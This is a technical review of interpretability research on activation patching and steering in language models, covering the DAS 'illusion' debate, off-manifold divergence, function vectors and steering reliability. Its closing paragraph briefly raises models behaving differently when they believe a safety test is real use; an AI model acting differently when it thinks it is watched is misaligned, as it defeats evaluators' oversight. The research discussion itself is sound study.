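The MLP effect was stronger for facts. In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) ran DAS in the MLP blocks of different layers on each of 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL can recall, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Patching along the resulting directions often made the model output the other fact's answer. Patching along only the row-space part, or replacing the whole hidden layer, had almost no effect. The difference between the two activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the null-space part and 0.4 with the row-space part.

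This may explain a finding by Hase and colleagues about ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to one MLP output matrix. They found that such edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. In the 2023 paper, Makelov and colleagues show that in layers 20 to 35 a ROME edit is close to an intervention along a single direction, and that removing the direction's null-space part eliminates nearly all of the effect. This is a problem for someone who takes the edit's success as evidence of where the model stores the fact, but not for someone who only wants to change the answer.

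### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reproduced the central measurements. Patching along the directions from their own search switched about 4% of answers in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. But they reject the word "illusion" and see such directions as discoveries about how networks represent information.

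They argue, first, that the test can reject a correct explanation. In the three-unit network, the direction of the third unit is (0, 0, 1), and its row-space part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching the third unit from 5 into 1 gives an output of 5. Patching with the row-space part raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the intended change, so the correct unit would count as illusory under the test.

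This result comes from the vector's length. The row-space part has a length of 0.45, and the patching formula multiplies by the length twice, so the effect is multiplied by 0.45², or about 0.2. If the experimenter first rescales the vector to length one, the output is 5 again. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale the vector, but they say in a footnote that this would make the discrepancy larger, when it actually removes it.

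Still, the test can't identify the misleading direction in this network. With rescaling, (1, 1, 0)/√2 also keeps its full effect. Without rescaling, it keeps 40%, twice as much as the correct unit. The network outputs a single number, so its row space has only one direction, and all test patches become identical after rescaling. GPT-2's output matrix has a 768-dimensional row space, so the test can distinguish between directions in that model. The objection therefore applies more to the example than to the GPT-2 results.

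Wu and colleagues also say that patches of this kind stay, by construction, within the region that natural inputs produce, which is true when the experimenter replaces the whole activation but not when they replace only its component along one direction. In the same small network, the patched activations (0, −1, 1) and (1, 0, −1) both fall outside that region.

#### How large is the effect?

A second dispute concerns the 4.2% of answers that switched. Wu and colleagues read this figure as a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 gets about 92% of these sentences right and they report accuracies around 85% for successful searches in other work. They add that a reduction in preference can be misleading. If the probability of the correct name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference would shrink by about 50%, but the answer would stay the same.

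The arithmetic is right, but GPT-2 starts out far more certain than that. Its average log-odds are about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1. Reducing the log-odds by 46.7% would bring the odds down to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that four attention heads write the name-order signal and three main ones read it, so we shouldn't expect any single component to switch the answer on its own. That seems reasonable, and it means that anyone who measured only the MLP direction's effect would take it for a meaningful part of the mechanism.

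The objection is stronger for the experiment on facts, where the researchers fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A method that only has to turn one "Paris" into one "Rome" may find a direction that works for no other fact, whether or not the model contains anything of interest. In the conference version, the researchers acknowledge that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Overfitting can't fully explain the name experiment, because they tested that one on new sentences.

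#### Which parts count as real?

The most basic disagreement is about what the parts of a model are. In the three-unit network, the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 contribute x and −x to the output, and the third unit contributes another x, so the network computes x − x + x. On this description, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes a real copy of the input that another component normally cancels. Wu and colleagues prefer to describe the network as copying its input in two ways.

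Makelov and colleagues concede in their first blog post that calling the result an illusion "may be considered a judgment call", and they show that rotating the hidden layer's axes makes the supposedly illusory direction look like the correct one. They answer that researchers have independent reasons to treat some parts of a real model as separate. For example, attention heads and MLP blocks do different kinds of work, and describing GPT-2's mechanism mainly in terms of the MLP direction would require mixing the two.

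They also tested this with an MLP that had random weights, scaled so that its output had the usual norm, and ran the search on its hidden layer. To avoid ruining the text, they kept GPT-2's real MLP and added only the change that the patch caused in the random one. The search found a direction with an even stronger effect than before. Nobody had trained the random MLP, so it can't contain a learned representation of name order. For the patch to work, the MLP only needs to receive the signal from earlier layers and be able to write in a direction that later layers read.

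This shows that the search would succeed even if GPT-2's own MLP had no cancelling copies of the signal, though it doesn't prove that there are none. It would also be strange for a model to learn exact cancellation in every MLP block between two communicating layers.

The conference version keeps the word "illusion". Its main text has no point-by-point answer to the reply, but Atticus Geiger, the reply's second author, also co-wrote the conference version. The remaining dispute is partly about that word. By the definition of faithfulness used here, the MLP patch is probably unfaithful, because most of its effect comes from a difference that the unpatched model can't use.

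### Why partial patches leave the manifold

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that partial patches often create unnatural activations, even when no one has searched for special directions. Christopher Potts co-wrote both this paper and the reply.

In a simple example, a class of activations fills a disc of radius r in two dimensions. Measured from the disc's centre, one activation is at (r, 0) on the right edge and another is at (0, r) on the top edge. Patching the first coordinate of the right-edge activation into the top-edge one gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

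In general, if patching any set of coordinates between any two natural activations always gives another natural activation, then patching one coordinate at a time can combine any naturally occurring value of the first coordinate with any naturally occurring value of the second, and so on. Every such combination must therefore be natural. If the region of natural activations is also convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Any other convex region contains at least one pair of activations for which a patch gives an activation outside the region.

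A partial patch is safe for every pair of inputs only if the patched coordinates can take any of their natural values, whatever values the other coordinates have. The theorem doesn't determine how often a patch leaves the region or how far it goes. A patch between two similar activations near the middle of the disc would stay inside the disc.

Patching can also move an activation off the manifold without changing its norm much. Suppose the disc of natural activations has a radius of 1 and its centre is at (100, 0), so natural norms run from 99 to 101. Replacing the first coordinate of (100, 1) with that of (99, 0) gives (99, 1). Its norm of 99.005 is within the natural range, but the point is 41% further from the centre than any natural activation can be.

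#### Three common methods

Grant and colleagues then measured divergence, the difference between natural activations and those after an intervention, for three methods in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first is additive steering with a coefficient of one class difference, which is the difference between the mean activations of two conditions. The second replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. The third is Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to patch.

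They compared each set of changed activations with natural activations that had the properties the intervention was meant to produce. For all three methods, the changed activations were farther from the natural ones, by Earth Mover's Distance, than two natural sets were from each other. Several other measures, including distance to the nearest natural activation, also showed differences. The result for mean differences is the most relevant to steering because it covers the mean matching discussed earlier.

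Grant and colleagues say that divergence alone doesn't invalidate the methods or their conclusions. Some divergence can't affect the result, so they distinguish harmless from "pernicious" divergence.

### Harmless and harmful divergence

A divergence d is harmless to the next step of a computation if it lies in the null space of that step's weight matrix W, because then

W(h + d) = Wh + Wd = Wh

The same idea extends to everything the model does after the intervention. If adding d to any relevant activation leaves the output unchanged, d is harmless to claims about the output. Suppose one component is normally 1 for small inputs and 3 for large ones, and later layers use only its sign. Patching the 1 into a large input creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the model responds as before because both values are positive.

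Divergence is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in a context the experimenter hasn't tested. Whether it counts as harmful also depends on what the experimenter claims. In the three-unit network, the natural state for an input of −1 is (−1, 0, −1). The correct patch and the misleading patch both produce states that differ from it only in directions the output weights ignore. Neither divergence matters if the claim is only that the output will be −1, but the misleading patch gives the wrong answer if the claim is about which unit carries the input.

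#### A unit that only an intervention activates

Grant and colleagues show how a hidden pathway can work with a network that sorts activations with four entries into classes A and B. It has three units, each with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and any positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations, which average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B, so steering from B to A adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

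| Activation | Norm | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1.41 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1.41 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after steering: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 1.32 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, shrunk to its original norm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
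| Second B after steering: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 1.32 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering moves both class B activations to class A, but the first one gets its entire score from unit 3, which is inactive for all four natural activations. The steering looks successful even though the network reaches the right answer in a way it never does for a real member of class A.

Restoring the norm doesn't switch unit 3 off. Steering raises the first activation's norm from 1 to 1.32, which is still between the two natural values. Shrinking the vector back to length 1 gives about (0.38, 0.38, 0.76, −0.38), and unit 3 is still active at 0.38 while the other two are inactive. No other norm would switch it off unless the direction also changed, because unit 3 has no constant term and multiplying the activation by a positive number doesn't change the sign of the unit's input.

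After steering, the second activation instead gets its score from unit 1, which also responds to a natural member of class A. Just one of the two cases therefore fits the paper's description of the intervention as crossing the boundary only through an unnatural circuit.

Grant and colleagues also project the steered activations onto the straight line between the two natural members of class A. This silences unit 3, but the score drops to zero, and they take this to confirm that the original effect came from divergence. After projection, both steered activations equal (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the mean of class A, which the network doesn't assign to class A. The projection therefore also shows that the average of natural activations may not behave like any of them.

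A test proposed for practical use checks whether the divergence changes the output when added to natural activations. The experimenter fits a flat surface through the nearest natural activations of the intended class, measures how the changed activation departs from that surface, and adds this departure to many natural activations. In the example, the departure for the first steered activation is (0, 0, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (1, 0, 1, 0) raises the score from 0.25 to 0.5 and activates unit 3, so the test correctly flags it. But the test would also flag the second activation, where unit 3 stays inactive, because it detects divergence that affects the output whether or not a hidden pathway is involved.

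#### Effects that appear in another context

A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, unit 3 and a signal from the context both feed into a third class, C. The first steered activation gives class A when that signal is below 0.75 and class C when it is above. None of the four natural activations gives class C unless the signal exceeds 1.25. An experimenter who tested the intervention only with weak context signals would miss this difference.

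Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Ruling it out completely would mean testing every possible context, which isn't feasible, so they recommend reporting how much an intervention diverges and checking whether its effect depends on the context. They also suggest comparing which units are active before and after the intervention. That comparison would have exposed the problem with the first steered activation.

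### Training patches to stay close to natural activations

Grant and colleagues try to reduce divergence by changing how DAS chooses its directions. Ordinary DAS rewards only the intended output, so it has no reason to prefer a natural activation over an unnatural one that gives the same answer. They add a second training objective, the counterfactual latent loss, which Grant had introduced earlier:

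1. The experimenter decides which values the relevant variables should have after the patch.
2. They find natural activations from inputs that already have those values.
3. The average of those activations, h*, becomes the target.
4. Training penalises the difference between the patched activation h′ and this target:

loss = ½‖h′ − h*‖² − ½ cos(h′, h*)

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Unlike a fixed norm, the target depends on what the patch is meant to represent. In the three-unit network, a patch from −1 into 1 would have the target (−1, 0, −1), the state for a real input of −1, whereas a fixed norm would allow any vector of length √2.

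Grant and colleagues added this loss to the usual one when applying Boundless DAS to a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model. When the added loss had a small weight, it lowered the Earth Mover's Distance without reducing the patches' accuracy. So at least some of the original divergence was unnecessary for the intended behaviour.

The more detailed results come from artificial data. Ten classes lay on a two-by-five grid, and each activation had 16 further entries of pure noise. A small network learned to recognise the classes. Grant and colleagues then trained one set of patches on behaviour alone and another only on a version of the new loss restricted to the directions that matter for the output. Divergence along the two meaningful axes was 0.032 with the behavioural loss and 0.007 with the new one, while accuracy was 99.7% and 99.9% respectively.

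Lower divergence also went with better transfer. Eight of the classes were split into a tightly spaced group and a widely spaced one, and directions learned on one group were tested on the other. Patches trained with the new loss did better on the new group. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on that group.

Divergence and accuracy were strongly correlated, but each increase of 0.01 in divergence predicted a loss of only about 0.34 percentage points in accuracy. If the same scale applied to the first experiment, the fall in divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 would predict a gain of less than one point. The 30 runs combined three training methods, two groups of classes and five random seeds, so some of the correlation may reflect other differences between the training methods. Nobody has yet shown the same relation in a language model.

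The choice of target also matters, because an average can be unnatural. In the ReLU example, the target for class A would be (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network does not classify as class A. Keeping the behavioural loss alongside the new loss, as in the Llama experiment, should discourage such solutions.

Grant and colleagues warn that reducing the size of a divergence "does not guarantee elimination of hidden pathways". In their example, moving the natural activation (1, 0, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 1, −0.01) switches on unit 3, even though it shifts the activation by only 0.01 units and changes its norm by less than 0.01%.

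## Must an effective intervention recreate a natural state?

An intervention can change a model's answer without producing the activation the model would have had if it had reached that answer by itself. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied one edit that worked at the scale of natural activations and one steering method that worked only at a much larger scale.

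### Editing a state that the model uses

Their first experiment uses a puzzle with known rules, so they could work out the correct continuation after any edit. The model reads a list of moves and writes the state after each one. A state has two visible bits and one hidden bit. One move flips the first visible bit, and another flips the second. Reversing the order of these two moves leaves the visible bits unchanged but gives the opposite hidden bit. The puzzle has two versions, named after the mathematical groups Q8 and D8, which update the hidden bit by different rules.

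Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out every intermediate state. They then gave it a correct list of states up to some point and, at layer 12, edited the activation of the token that reports the current hidden bit:

h′ = h + Π(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

Here s is the current state, s̃ is the same state with the hidden bit flipped, and μ is the average activation for a state. Π projects the difference onto a chosen 16-dimensional subspace, which the paper calls a register. The printed token stays the same. If the model computes from the edited activation, the next hidden bit should follow from s̃ instead of s.

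It did so in 80% of cases in Q8 and 91% in D8. After random edits of the same rank, the rate was about 2%, so the model almost always continued from the printed state. In Mistral 7B, the register edit worked in 93% and 94% of cases. Of the 3,584 dimensions, one was enough in Q8 and two were enough in D8.

Two controls tested whether the edit had only inserted an answer. When the experimenters kept the edited state and changed the next move, the predicted bit changed to match. They also copied in an activation from another prompt in which the flipped state actually occurred but led to the opposite next bit. The model applied the current move in 80% of cases in Q8 and 90% in D8, and otherwise gave the other prompt's next bit.

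The result also depended on training. The original Qwen model and a version trained only on final answers stayed at chance, although a simple classifier could read the hidden bit perfectly from the same token in all three models. An activation can therefore contain a value that later layers don't use in this way.

The results are strong, but in this puzzle, flipping the hidden bit before a move always flips it after the move too. A model that worked out the original result and then inverted it would therefore pass the same tests, though this seems a less likely mechanism.

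It is also unclear how much the model normally depends on the register. In Q8, cutting one attention connection from the edited token removed 94% of the edit's effect. When the token was not edited, the model apparently still predicted about 80% of the next bits correctly after the same cut, so it may have another source for the hidden bit.

The edit is ordinary additive steering by a single difference-of-means vector, restricted to a small subspace, and it does not constrain the activation's norm. Replacing the whole activation with the average for the flipped state worked no better.

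### Function vectors and natural activations

Shih and colleagues compared this edit with function vectors, a widely used form of additive steering. A function vector is the average output of a few attention heads that help the model perform a task, taken over prompts that demonstrate the task. The experimenter multiplies this vector by a coefficient and adds it to the model's activations on another prompt.

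In the Q8 puzzle, a function vector produced the intended next bit in 64% of new examples. Its update was about 2.2 times as long as the register edit, and the median cosine between the two was 0.25. At most 13% of the update's squared length lay in the register's subspace. Shih and colleagues conclude that the function vector doesn't write directly to the register.

However, an update 2.19 times as long as the register edit, with a cosine of 0.254 to it, still moves the activation about 56% as far in the edit's direction as the edit itself does. That would put the activation just past the midpoint between the two values of the hidden bit, which might be enough to flip many answers. Removing the part of the function vector that lies in the register's subspace and repeating the test would show how much that part contributes.

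#### Five interventions

In the main comparison, Qwen 2.5 7B changes verbs from present to past tense, and Llama 3.1 8B translates English words into Spanish. Each prompt gives ten examples followed by a new word. Each prompt has a correct version and a shuffled version, in which the same answers are paired with the wrong words, so "dog" might appear with the Spanish for "cat".

All the interventions start from the shuffled prompt and change only its last token's activation:

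1. Replace it with the activation from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and again at every later layer.
2. Make that replacement only at the chosen layer.
3. Add the function vector at the chosen layer.
4. Add the function vector after shrinking it to the length of the natural change, which is the difference between the correct and shuffled activations at that layer.
5. Add some other direction, scaled to the function vector's full length.

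The chosen layer was 7 in Qwen and 8 in Llama. Shih and colleagues measured how much each intervention raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, averaged over 64 new prompts. The table shows this gain as a share of the gain from replacing the activation at all later layers.

| Intervention | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activation, chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
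| Correct activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, full length | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| This prompt's natural change, lengthened | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change, lengthened | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Another task's function vector, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The full-length vectors had norms of 210.8 in Qwen and 20.2 in Llama, which are 77 and 26 times the median natural changes of 2.74 and 0.78. They worked well at that length but did almost nothing when shrunk to natural size.

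Size alone doesn't explain why function vectors work. In Llama, the function vector was the only direction that worked. In Qwen, three other directions worked at least as well, including a vector for a different task, and even a random direction had some effect. A function vector's success therefore doesn't always mean that the model is responding to the task the vector was built from.

The failure at natural length is roughly what we would expect if the effect were proportional to the vector's length. In Qwen, 0.544 divided by 77 is 0.007, which matches the measured value. In Llama, the same calculation gives 0.032, which is within the 95% confidence interval of −0.002 to 0.035. The test shows that a small push had a small effect, with no sign of a separate mechanism that acts only at high strength.

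#### How unnatural is 77 times the natural change?

The natural change may be small because Shih and colleagues compared two prompts that contain the same words and differ only in how the answers are paired. Activations for two unrelated prompts could differ much more. The ratio of 77 compares the push with this one natural change, as the paper acknowledges, and doesn't measure how far the steered activation is from natural activations in general.

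The choice of layer also matters. The function vector comes from heads in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama, but the experimenters added it at layers 7 and 8. On a correct prompt, those heads haven't run by then, so the natural activation could hardly resemble the steered one, even if the vector were a perfect copy of something the model computes later. Comparing the two after the heads have run would be a fairer test.

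Another experiment suggests that later layers do use the vector itself. Shih and colleagues added the vector at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. For all 14 vectors tested, subtraction eliminated the task-specific effect unless it came after about layer 22 in Qwen or layer 18 in Llama. The early layers evidently had not converted the vector into a lasting representation of the task. The vector may stay in the residual stream until it reaches the layers that normally respond to those heads.

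The vector doesn't seem to represent "the correct answer" in general either. When prompts assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels, unsteered Qwen followed the assignment in 93% of pairs and Llama in 70%. But the steering effect did not reverse when the assignment did, and some of it stayed with the same literal label.

So steering can succeed without recreating the natural activation at the steered layer. But the evidence covers only one task and one layer in each model, and Shih and colleagues chose both for strong steering effects. The tasks also differed between Qwen and Llama, so the contrast between their results may have little to do with the models themselves.

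### Why the natural activation failed

Replacing the last token's activation at one layer failed because later attention blocks still received activations from the shuffled examples. If the experimenters had replaced every token's activation at that layer, the rest of the model would have run exactly as it does on the correct prompt, since later layers receive no other input. An activation that is natural for its own prompt may therefore not fit another prompt.

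It is less clear that an activation must also fit the layers around it. Replacing the activation at every later layer restored the right answer on all 64 prompts in both models. But the last replacement comes after the final block, where the activation alone determines the next token, so that replacement would have produced the same first token of the answer without the earlier ones.

Other patching experiments suggest that a single natural activation can be enough to change a model's output if it is patched in at a late layer. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions that tell a model to avoid a word. Replacing the activation at one position with its value from a run without the instruction had no effect in layers 0 to 17, because later layers could still get information about the instruction from other positions. When the model had obeyed the instruction, the same patch raised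 the forbidden word's probability by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) copied activations from a model trained to resist misleading suggestions into the original model. Copying one activation at layer 26 recovered 78% of the trained model's accuracy gain on prompts that only the trained model had answered correctly. Early layers contributed little. The copied activation was natural for the trained model but may not have been for the original.

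An attention block's output at a single layer is a smaller part of the computation, because it is only one addition to the stream. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that examples with misleading labels led Pythia-1B to give wrong answers. Patching the attention outputs of layer 7 alone recovered 47.8% of the loss, the most for any single layer. Layers 10 and 11 recovered 25.9% and 42.4% separately, and patching all three together recovered nearly all of the loss. The separate effects add up to more than 100%, so each patch worked without the others.

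These results make "fit" more specific. Before patching one token, an experimenter needs to know whether the relevant information has reached that token and whether later layers will take in conflicting information from elsewhere. The activation's norm and its distance from the manifold don't show either of these things.

### How much does the effect vary between inputs?

The average effect of a steering vector is fairly predictable. *How Far Can You Steer?* selected 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength on one set of questions and tested them on another. The average gain in the probability of the intended answer was 0.125 on the first set and 0.124 on the second, and the rank correlation between the two sets was 0.945. The smooth curves that Xu and colleagues fitted also describe averages.

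A steering vector's effect on a single input is much harder to predict than its average effect. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested seven ways of writing the prompts used to compute the vector. All seven produced the intended shift on average, but each often moved individual answers the wrong way.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reports the same pattern for Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Steering worked on average, but its effect varied in size from question to question and was unreliable for many of the behaviours.

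Stronger steering doesn't solve this. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that about a quarter of prompts hardly responded at ordinary strengths. Very strong steering affected almost all of them, but often made the text incoherent or irrelevant.

#### Direction and distance as predictors

In Braun's experiments, steering vectors worked more reliably when the activation differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the examples with and without the behaviour were better separated along the vector. Neither property measures how far steering pushes an activation from natural ones. Braun concludes that vectors are unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates the behaviour.

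In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared direction and distance more directly. They steered three small models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts at many strengths, which gave 1.4 million answers. A judge model marked each answer as successful, under-steered (the concept is missing) or over-steered (the answer is incoherent). As strength increased, success rose and then fell. The best range of strengths varied widely between concepts and somewhat less between prompts.

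They then trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the activations of the first few generated tokens. For each token, it compared the steered activation with the activation for the same text without steering. The most useful information was the concept score, which is the cosine between the steered activation and the steering vector, and whether the change caused by steering still pointed along that vector in later layers. The length of the change was less useful.

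The classifier recognised 87% to 93% of over-steered answers, but it mistook 20% to 37% of successful answers for under-steered ones. Over-steering is evidently easy to detect from the activations, while successful steering is harder to distinguish from under-steering.

This is evidence that direction predicts success better than distance from the same token's unsteered activation. However, that distance doesn't measure how far an activation is from the manifold, since an activation could move far while staying on the manifold or leave it by moving only slightly.

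Billa (2026) found in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* that steering works best when a concept already lines up with the model's output. Billa applied the final normalisation layer and unembedding matrix directly to the activations at each layer and counted how often this gave the right next token. In each of five models, the best layer's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect across about two dozen contrasting pairs, such as Europe and Asia.

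Some of that correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero on both measures. Without them, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed above 0.8 in the other three.

Billa also sorted the prompts on which steering failed. In 30% to 90% of failures, depending on the kind of question, the prompt's activation pointed away from the concept. Another 10% to 27% were unusually far from the average activation and sensitive to small random changes, and 10% to 35% looked just like successes. Distance from the average could therefore explain only a minority of failures, although it is a crude measure of naturalness, as the weekday circle showed.

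#### Distance and damage

The size of the added vector is a better guide to damage. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, the vector's length relative to the typical activation norm had a rank correlation of 0.819 with the rise in prediction error on Wikipedia text. Random vectors of the same length as the steering vectors had almost no effect on the intended behaviour. A long vector is likely to harm the text whether or not it produces the intended behaviour.

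*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) likewise found that steering methods that succeeded in adding a concept made the model substantially less fluent and less able to follow instructions.

None of these studies measured each steered activation's distance from the manifold and checked whether that distance predicted the effect of steering on the corresponding input. In-Distribution Steering comes close by adjusting steering strength according to a Mahalanobis distance, but its results compare average performance.

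### Which aims need a natural state?

Explaining how a model normally does something requires activations it could normally produce, or good evidence that any departure from them makes no difference. Otherwise, the result may come from a hidden pathway. Distance alone can't show whether a departure matters because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out, a signal based on divergence responds to harmless and harmful departures alike.

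The register experiment offers better evidence because it tests what the model does next with the edited value. An experimenter can change the following move and check whether the answer changes as the rule requires. Most behaviours don't have such a clear rule. Nobody can say exactly what a model should do after an edit to its "truthfulness", for example, so this test is hard to apply to the concepts people most often steer.

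An intervention meant only to change an output doesn't need to recreate a natural state. For that purpose, a function vector 77 times as long as the natural change could be acceptable if it worked on new inputs and left the rest of the text intact. Shih and colleagues measured only the relative probability of two answers, so their results don't show how such a large vector would affect longer text.

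A third aim is to learn how a model would behave if it believed something, for example that a safety test was real use. The model's internal state matters here even though the aim concerns outputs. If steering changes behaviour without recreating the belief's usual effects on later computation, the steered model may act differently from one that really holds the belief.
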